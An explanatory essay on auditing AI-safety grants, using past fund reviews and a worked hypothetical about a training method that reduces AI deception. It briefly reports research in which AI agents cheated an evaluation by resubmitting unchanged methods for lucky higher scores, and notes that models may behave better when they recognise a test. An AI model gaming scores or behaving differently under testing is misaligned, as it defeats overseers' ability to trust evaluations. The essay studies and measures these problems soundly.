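In Bergal and colleagues' report, managers explain why they made particular grants, and sometimes what they thought later. Linchuan Zhang recommended $200,000 for three engineers to build Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. He reasoned that they would otherwise have earned money to donate or done something worse. By June 2023 he thought the team was doing at least as well as he had expected, but he had "grown more confused" about the grant's value, partly because money for such projects had become scarcer. He recorded a counterfactual and was willing to change his mind; most evaluations of this kind include less. He did not report checking whether the engineers would have done something else without the grant.

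Other notes show how prior beliefs shape these decisions. Bergal did not look closely at survey data on the podcast because she already strongly favored funding it. This was probably a sensible use of her time for a $23,544 grant, but it means the data could not have changed her mind. Oliver Habryka doubted the direction of the research behind the $220,000 stipend. He still counted the fund's grants to that researcher among its best of recent years, because the work had shown that his doubts were at least partly wrong. His initial skepticism makes his praise better evidence of the work's quality than an enthusiast's would be, but it provides little evidence about what the researcher would have done without the money.

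Outsiders have been more critical. *Review of Past Grants* examined the fund's $100,000 grant for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. The reviewer found no game and also questioned the grant's additionality, arguing that even a finished game would have added little because free videos from 2017 already explained the problem clearly.

A manager of the fund replied that grants for this kind of speculative outreach had rarely worked out and that he was no longer keen on them. He agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations of past grants. It had commissioned some, but the managers were unhappy with the results and looking for a better approach. The fund had no public data on how many of the people it had paid to learn new skills were doing useful work years later. Informal internal checks had suggested that these grants often helped,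 and the managers hoped to work with outside evaluators to reduce bias.

The widest review of the fund's grants came from outside. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, judged 23 grants from late 2018 and early 2019, after leaving out five because of conflicts of interest. He relied mostly on brief internet searches:

| Sempere's judgment | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
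| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, met or exceeded expectations. If the six with unclear outcomes also did, the share would be 74 percent. Sempere first took silence as a sign of failure, but he followed up and found that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

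Sempere judged how projects turned out, not what the grants caused. The fund had given $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but a good channel can grow without a grant, and Miles also had income from supporters. Sempere thought it mattered more whether viewers became researchers or donors, which was still unknown.

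The evaluations answer the four questions as follows:

| Evaluation | Theory written first? | Serious rival tested? | Who judged? | Compared with the unfunded case? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS alumni surveys | No measures fixed in advance | No | Alumni and MATS staff | Only through alumni's guesses |
| AI Safety Camp assessment | No measures fixed in advance | Raised, but not resolved | Outside assessors | No comparison group |
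| Richardson | Regrantors published reasons | Discussed for Timaeus | A Manifund employee | Only by judgment |
| Bergal and colleagues | In some cases | Seldom | The managers who chose the grants | Only by judgment |
| *Review of Past Grants* | The fund had a stated aim | Yes, existing free videos | An outside critic | Informally |
| Sempere | The fund had published reasons | No | An outsider | No |

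### The complaint about informal criteria

In June 2025 the head of an advocacy group in Washington published a broader criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that none of the five main institutional funders of AI safety work applied formal criteria to most applications for AI governance grants. One funder had told him that his group's counterfactual impact did not meet its bar, but did not say what the bar was or how it had estimated the impact. He had previously helped counties award grants for homelessness services, using rubrics that gave a set number of points for results such as finding people apartments. He wanted AI funders to use similar rubrics, with room for written exceptions.

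These funders had all turned his group down, and it had just run out of money, so he had an obvious interest in the matter. But he sent them a draft a week before publication. Several corrected details, but he reported that none disputed the central claim. One manager wrongly told him that no functioning fund had formal criteria, though he could cite several that did. Another said that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgment. A third worried that scoring groups on their meetings with Congress would lead them to arrange useless ones.

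Funders have used some formal methods to evaluate alignment grants. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations, though it weighed them as a whole. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold. Longview Philanthropy said it gave donors numerical predictions for the grants it recommended. But a single score does not record why a manager expected a project to succeed, so nobody can later check which part of the reasoning was wrong.

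A detailed rubric would fix that and make favoritism easier to spot, but it would not show what a grant caused. A group could earn full marks for holding meetings and drafting amendments even if Congress would have passed the same law without them.

Grantmakers in this field can learn from the earlier steps, because they can see whether a researcher published and whether anybody used the work. The critic was too pessimistic about those steps in also arguing that grantmakers cannot learn from experience because they never see whether a grant made a catastrophe less likely. If they follow only the projects they funded, they learn much less about additionality, meaning whether the work would have happened without the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes proposals that narrowly passed or failed, but it fictionalizes them to protect the applicants, so readers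 cannot find out what happened to the rejected ones.

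## How an alignment grant could be audited without randomization

In a hypothetical case, a foundation pays three researchers $300,000 to spend a year developing a training method that makes AI models less likely to deceive their users. The researchers publish the method, and an AI developer uses it to train its next model, which deceives users less often than the previous one did. The foundation wants to tell its donors that its grant made AI more honest, and it asks an auditor whether it can justifiably say so.

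The foundation cannot go back and refuse the grant, and it has funded nothing else quite like it. But its claim consists of four smaller ones, and the auditor can look for different evidence on each:

| Claim | What might have happened otherwise | Best available evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The grant made the work happen | The team does the work anyway, or does it later | Narrowly rejected applicants, lotteries among tied applicants, forecasts recorded before the decision |
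| The method works | The same model, trained without the method, deceives just as rarely | An experiment |
| The work led to adoption | The developer invents the same method itself | Dated documents, checked against a named rival explanation |
| Adoption reduced failures | The developer uses another method that works equally well | Tests of the new model trained both ways |

If one of these claims is false, the foundation's larger claim fails too, unless the grant also helped in some other way. It therefore makes sense to start by testing whether the method works, since that is the cheapest claim to test.

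### Training models with and without the method

Researchers can copy an AI model, train one copy with the method and another without it, and observe both outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), for the same starting model. They can't do this with a person, who cannot both take a course and skip it. The foundation doesn't have to randomize its grants to make this comparison. Training involves some chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the auditor should ask for several runs of each kind.

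Suppose she pays for ten runs. The five models trained with the method deceive in 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 percent of tests, an average of 12 percent. The five given the developer's ordinary training deceive in 27, 29, 30, 31 and 33 percent, an average of 30 percent. Every model trained with the method deceived less often than every model trained without it. The method's effect is 30 − 12 = 18 points. A copy that received neither kind of training deceives in 40 percent of tests, but using it as the baseline would overstate the effect as 40 − 12 = 28 points, because the developer would have given its model the ordinary training anyway.

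Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran many experiments of this kind. They had AI agents invent the training methods. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and worked on ten failures, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. Each method had about 30 minutes on one specialized processor to improve a small, openly available model. A separate program then measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

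gap closed = (score − untrained score) ÷ (perfect score − untrained score)

In the hypothetical experiment, the untrained model is honest in 60 percent of tests and the method raises this to 88 percent, so it closes (88 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 70 percent of the gap to full honesty. Ordinary training closes 25 percent. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and human researchers' ideas closed 20 percent.

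A method can score well on one test without making a model much safer. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimize a single benchmark, or standard test, the improvement did not generalize, so their main experiments used three to five benchmarks for each failure. They tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and in the simulated conversations for almost all of them. The researchers also rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions. The auditor should ask for a similar check, because a model could avoid deceiving anyone by refusing every question, but it would be useless.

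Researchers also tend to report the best of many attempts. The winning methods in this study were each the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their scores upward. If 150 methods were all useless and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the luckiest method would still appear to gain about 8 points. The study's monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The auditor should therefore retest the winner with new training runs and new questions.

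*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) similarly compared an automated system for fixing safety failures with simpler baselines. But such experiments need a failure that researchers can already measure. If the foundation had funded theoretical work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, the auditor would have no benchmark to run and would have to rely largely on specialists' judgment.

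### Narrowly rejected applicants

Even a perfect experiment on the method doesn't show whether the team would have done the work without the grant. Since the auditor can't observe that directly, she can look at teams that narrowly missed funding. Suppose the foundation scored 100 applications and funded the top 40. She can compare the 20 teams just above the cutoff with the 20 just below it. If their scores hardly differ, the teams may not differ much either, and the rejected teams' record suggests what the funded ones would have done without the money. Economists call a more refined version of this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

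Whether a grant application succeeds depends a good deal on luck. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis of 2,705 grant applications, which estimated that 59 percent of the 620 successful ones would sometimes have failed with different reviewers. Wang also reports that when extra government money let an American health institute fund 165 projects below its usual funding line, those projects had about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 projects above it.

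However, scores partly predict later success. Wang found that among papers a computer-science conference had rejected, those with the highest average scores were later cited more than a random selection would have been. The teams just below the foundation's line are therefore probably a little weaker than those just above it, so comparing them may make the grants look slightly more useful than they were.

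Suppose 14 of the 20 funded teams completed their projects, and 9 of the 20 rejected teams completed theirs anyway:

14/20 − 9/20 = 70% − 45% = 25 percentage points

With groups this small, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.15

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from about −5 to +55 points. The figures are compatible with the grants making no difference or with half the projects depending on them. If the completion rates stayed the same, the foundation would need about 60 teams in each group to have a four-in-five chance of ruling out zero effect.

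As with the training course, even an exact figure of 25 points would give only a range for the probability that a particular team's completed project depended on its grant, here 36 to 79 percent.

The auditor also has to find out what happened to the rejected teams. Decullier, Huot and Chapuis (2014), in *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme*, tried to follow 481 clinical research projects, funded and unfunded, and obtained information on 366. If the auditor could not reach three of the 20 rejected teams and counted them as failures, but all three had finished, the true gap would be 10 points instead of 25.

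### What grants add in other sciences

Comparisons like this have often found that research grants add little. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. They attribute this small effect to researchers competing for money from several sources, so that those who lose one grant can often find another.

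In *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023) followed applicants to the European Research Council for up to nine years. They found no significant effect on publications or citations for applicants near the funding line. When they instead compared changes in winners' and losers' output over time, they found benefits in several fields, apparently because the top-ranked applicants gained. If the invented team was the foundation's clear favorite, a comparison of applicants near the line may therefore be a poor guide to what its grant achieved.

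The results also depend on what researchers count. Bajgar and Karapetyan (2025), in *Research Grants and Independent Scientific Contributions*, found that Czech medical grants led to about two more papers in five years, an increase of 17 percent, but that papers with the grant holder as first or last author, which usually indicates a leading role, rose by 40 percent. For the invented grant, the number of papers would be a poor measure because a rejected researcher who dropped the method and wrote about something else would look just as productive. The auditor should ask whether the proposed project went ahead.

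Grants seem to matter more when researchers have few alternatives. Ghirelli and colleagues describe a study of scientists in the former Soviet Union who had no other funding at the time. A grant led to two more publications in three years and made recipients more likely to stay in science. The auditor should therefore ask the nine rejected teams that finished their work who paid for it. If other funders did, the 25 points measure what this foundation added to a field with several funders, but would understate what the field would lose if all of those funders withdrew.

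### Drawing lots among tied applicants

If reviewers cannot choose between some applicants, the foundation can draw lots among them. Winners and losers then differ only by chance. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes a lottery for small grants in the humanities and social sciences. Reviewers first reject applications that fall below a quality threshold, and the Academy then draws the winners from the remaining 60 percent or so. The Academy began the trial in 2022 and has extended it to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and three years was too short to judge the research they produced.

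New Zealand's Health Research Council has run a similar lottery since 2013. A study involving HERC, a health economics center at the University of Oxford, followed 88 of the lottery's applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as much as losers, with a 95 percent interval from 0.67 to 1.39. Even a fair lottery can be uninformative if few people enter it, and here the grants could have reduced output by a third or raised it by 39 percent.

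Applicants may tolerate lotteries better than funders expect. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* reports that only 25 percent of the New Zealand applicants who answered a survey thought a lottery inappropriate for the grant they had sought, although fewer supported lotteries for other kinds of grant.

True ties are uncommon, however. In a Swiss study, *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, panels used random selection for only 8 of 134 applications. At that rate, a foundation with a similar number of applicants would need 15 rounds to collect 120 tied teams, enough for two groups of 60. It would need fewer rounds if it drew lots among all applicants whose ranking is too uncertain to justify a sharp cutoff, as other Swiss researchers have proposed.

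### Forecasts recorded before the decision

Lotteries and near-threshold comparisons estimate average effects, but the foundation also wants to know how the grant affects this team. Before deciding on the grant, the foundation's staff can write down how likely the team is to finish the method with the money and without it. In the invented case, they wrote 80 percent with the money and 30 percent without it.

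FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes a real exercise of this sort. The company, which sells an AI forecasting tool, collected 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money at the end of July 2026. For each, it asked whether named outsiders would take some costly public action based on the project's new work by the end of 2028. The tool estimated the probability if a donor gave nothing, part of the missing money or all of it, and allowed for the chance that other donors would step in. Three of the results were:

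| Project | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Gives nothing | Gives part | Gives all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI, an advocacy group | 250 parliamentarians outside the US sign its campaign statements | 39% | 54% | 70% |
| Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models | Two AI developers or government institutes document using its tools in official tests | 21% | 25% | 31% |
| Timaeus, the research group that Manifund had supported earlier | Two outside groups use or extend its methods | 46% | 47% | 49% |

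With full funding, Timaeus is more likely than Transluce to reach its outcome, but the donation raises Transluce's chances by 10 points and Timaeus's by only 3. A donor who looked only at the last column could easily mistake a project that is likely to succeed for one that needs the money. FutureSearch points out that the outcomes are not equally valuable, so a donor can't rank the projects by these differences.

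A dated forecast stops the foundation from deciding afterwards that the team had obviously needed its grant. But nobody can verify the predicted difference between a team's chances of finishing with and without a grant, because each team either gets the money or doesn't. Suppose two forecasters each give 20 teams a 70 percent chance of finishing with a grant, but one puts the chance without a grant at 20 percent and the other at 65 percent. If the foundation funds all 20 teams and 14 finish, both forecasters look equally accurate, although one estimated that a grant raises the chance by 50 percentage points and the other by 5.

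The foundation can partly solve this problem by recording the same forecasts for teams it turns down. If 9 of 20 rejected teams finish, a forecast of 20 percent was probably too low and one of 65 percent too high, at least for teams near the funding cutoff. This is a good reason to make forecasts before the decision, because afterward staff are likely to write them only for the teams the foundation funds.

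Forecasters also disagree a great deal about what will happen without a donation. FutureSearch put three of its questions to an ordinary AI agent, including one about the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to prove how a company trained its model. FutureSearch's tool gave the project an 11 percent chance of success without a donation, while the agent gave it 28 percent. This 17-point gap is larger than the 16-point increase that the tool attributed to a full donation. FutureSearch trusts its tool because the tool has beaten other agents on thousands of different questions. That record is relevant, but it doesn't show that the tool can estimate the effect of a grant.

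### Following the method into the company

Tracing is most useful for the claim that the team's work led to adoption. A company made one decision and probably left records of it. The auditor should first name the strongest rival explanation, which is that the developer's own researchers were already building the same method. She can then look for documents that would distinguish the two accounts. In the invented case, the developer lets her see the following:

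- In January, its engineers write a planning note about deception. It lists two possible fixes, and neither is the team's method.
- On March 3, the team publishes its paper and code.
- On March 20, an engineer copies the team's code, including a setting whose name the team had misspelled.
- In April, the engineers test the method against the two fixes in the planning note and choose the method.
- In June, the developer trains its new model.

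The misspelling is the best evidence, because engineers who had written their own version would be very unlikely to make the same mistake. The planning note also counts against the rival explanation, since a method already under development would probably have appeared in it. If the note had described the same method in detail two months before the paper appeared, the auditor would have had to reject the foundation's account, unless the team had shared its work early.

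An auditor who has only public documents will usually learn less. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic mentioned using Transluce's tool Docent in its system card for Claude 4, the report it published on the model and how it was tested. No flagship system card from Anthropic or OpenAI has mentioned Transluce's tools since then, although Transluce says that Docent is widely used. From the system cards alone, an auditor could not tell whether the companies had stopped using the tool or had only stopped mentioning it. They could also have switched to a similar tool released by the British government's AI safety institute. Foundations that want better evidence could ask developers for internal records under a confidentiality agreement, and ask grantees to log their contacts with companies as they happen.

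The planning note also lists the fixes that the developer would probably have used without the team's work. These fixes play the same role as the job that the welder's cousin would have given her, but the auditor can find out how well they work, because the developer can train a model with them.

She should also consider the rival explanation that AI agents would have found an equally good method. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for fixing one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and they had much less time than the invented team's year. But each agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 6.4 hours would cost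 about $130, plus the computing for training. A developer could easily afford to try this, and the auditor could ask it to include the result in the comparison.

### Separating the method from other improvements

The developer's old model deceived users in 8 of every 10,000 conversations, and the new one does so in 5. The two models also differ in many other ways. To isolate the method, the developer trains a second version of the new model that is identical except that it uses the better of the two fixes from the planning note. It deceives users in 6 of every 10,000 conversations, so the improvement divides as follows:

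8 − 5 = (8 − 6) + (6 − 5)

The first bracket is the part due to everything else that changed, and the second is due to the method. A foundation that compared only the old and new models would have claimed three times the method's real effect.

The developer can test both versions in simulated conversations, so it doesn't have to release the worse one. But it would need about 860,000 conversations with each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between deception rates of 6 and 5 in 10,000. Testers can use fewer conversations if they choose situations that provoke deception more often, but the results are then a weaker guide to how often ordinary users encounter it.

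Developers can run such tests on large models without repeating all of training. Chen and colleagues had an AI agent write new training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65 percent in simulated conversations, compared with 72 percent for the model that Anthropic released. This was an early study, and the 65 percent may be too high because the agent was optimizing for the same kind of test.

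Even good tests are only a substitute for observing what a model does in use. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, so in their work on larger models they rejected methods that made this more likely. The worst failures may be too rare to appear in testing. If testers see no failures in 3,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

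### What the auditor may write

The evidence on the invented grant justifies some statements and not others:

| Claim | The auditor may write | She may not write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The grant made the work happen | "Staff estimated beforehand that the grant would raise the team's chance of finishing from 30 to 80 percent. Among similar teams, funded ones finished more often, but this could be chance." | "Without us, this work would not exist." |
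| The method works | "In repeated experiments, the method cut deception from 30 to 12 percent of tests, compared with ordinary training." | "The method makes AI models honest." |
| The work led to adoption | "The developer took the method from this team's code. We found no sign that it was building the same method itself." | "The developer had no other way to reduce deception." |
| Adoption reduced failures | "In simulated conversations, the new model deceived users 5 times in 10,000, against 6 times with the developer's next choice." | "The grant made a catastrophe less likely." |

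If the foundation wants a single figure, the auditor can multiply the grant's estimated effect on the team's chance of finishing by the method's effect on failures:

(0.80 − 0.30) × (6 − 5) = 0.5 fewer deceptions per 10,000 conversations

This assumes that the developer would have adopted the method no matter who paid for it, and that nobody else would have invented it. The 0.50 is also a forecast that nobody can check. If the grant raised the team's chance of finishing by only 5 percentage points, the answer is 0.05, so the auditor should report a range. If the team would have finished a year later without the grant, the foundation can take credit only for speeding up the work by a year.

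### When an audit costs more than it is worth

An audit this thorough would be a waste of money for many grants. Suppose the auditor works for 100 hours at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, and the computing costs another $5,000. The total of $20,000 is 7 percent of the invented grant, but more than twice the $9,000 that two of Manifund's regrantors gave for an updated survey of AI safety research. The researchers and the developer would also have to spend time answering questions.

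For a funder, the main benefit of an audit is that it may improve later decisions. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it will persuade the foundation to move $500,000 to projects that achieve 20 percent more per dollar. The expected gain is:

0.10 × $500,000 × 0.20 = $10,000

That is half the cost of the audit. If the foundation plans to spend $2 million on similar work, the expected gain is $40,000 and the audit is worthwhile. The size of the grant therefore matters less than how much future spending the result could influence. A small grant that tests a new kind of project may deserve a full audit, while a large one the foundation will never repeat may not.

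Some of the evidence takes little enough money and time to collect for every grant. FutureSearch spent $57 on all 54 of its forecasts, or about $3 per proposal. Staff can write down in a few minutes what they expect from a project and what they think would happen without it. Ten 30-minute training runs take five hours on one processor. Finding rejected applicants and obtaining a company's records are the expensive parts, and a foundation could reserve these for its largest grants and a random sample of the small ones. If it audited 5 of 50 small grants at $20,000 per audit, the cost would average $2,000 per small grant. Because it had drawn the five at random, it could use them to judge the rest, though only roughly.
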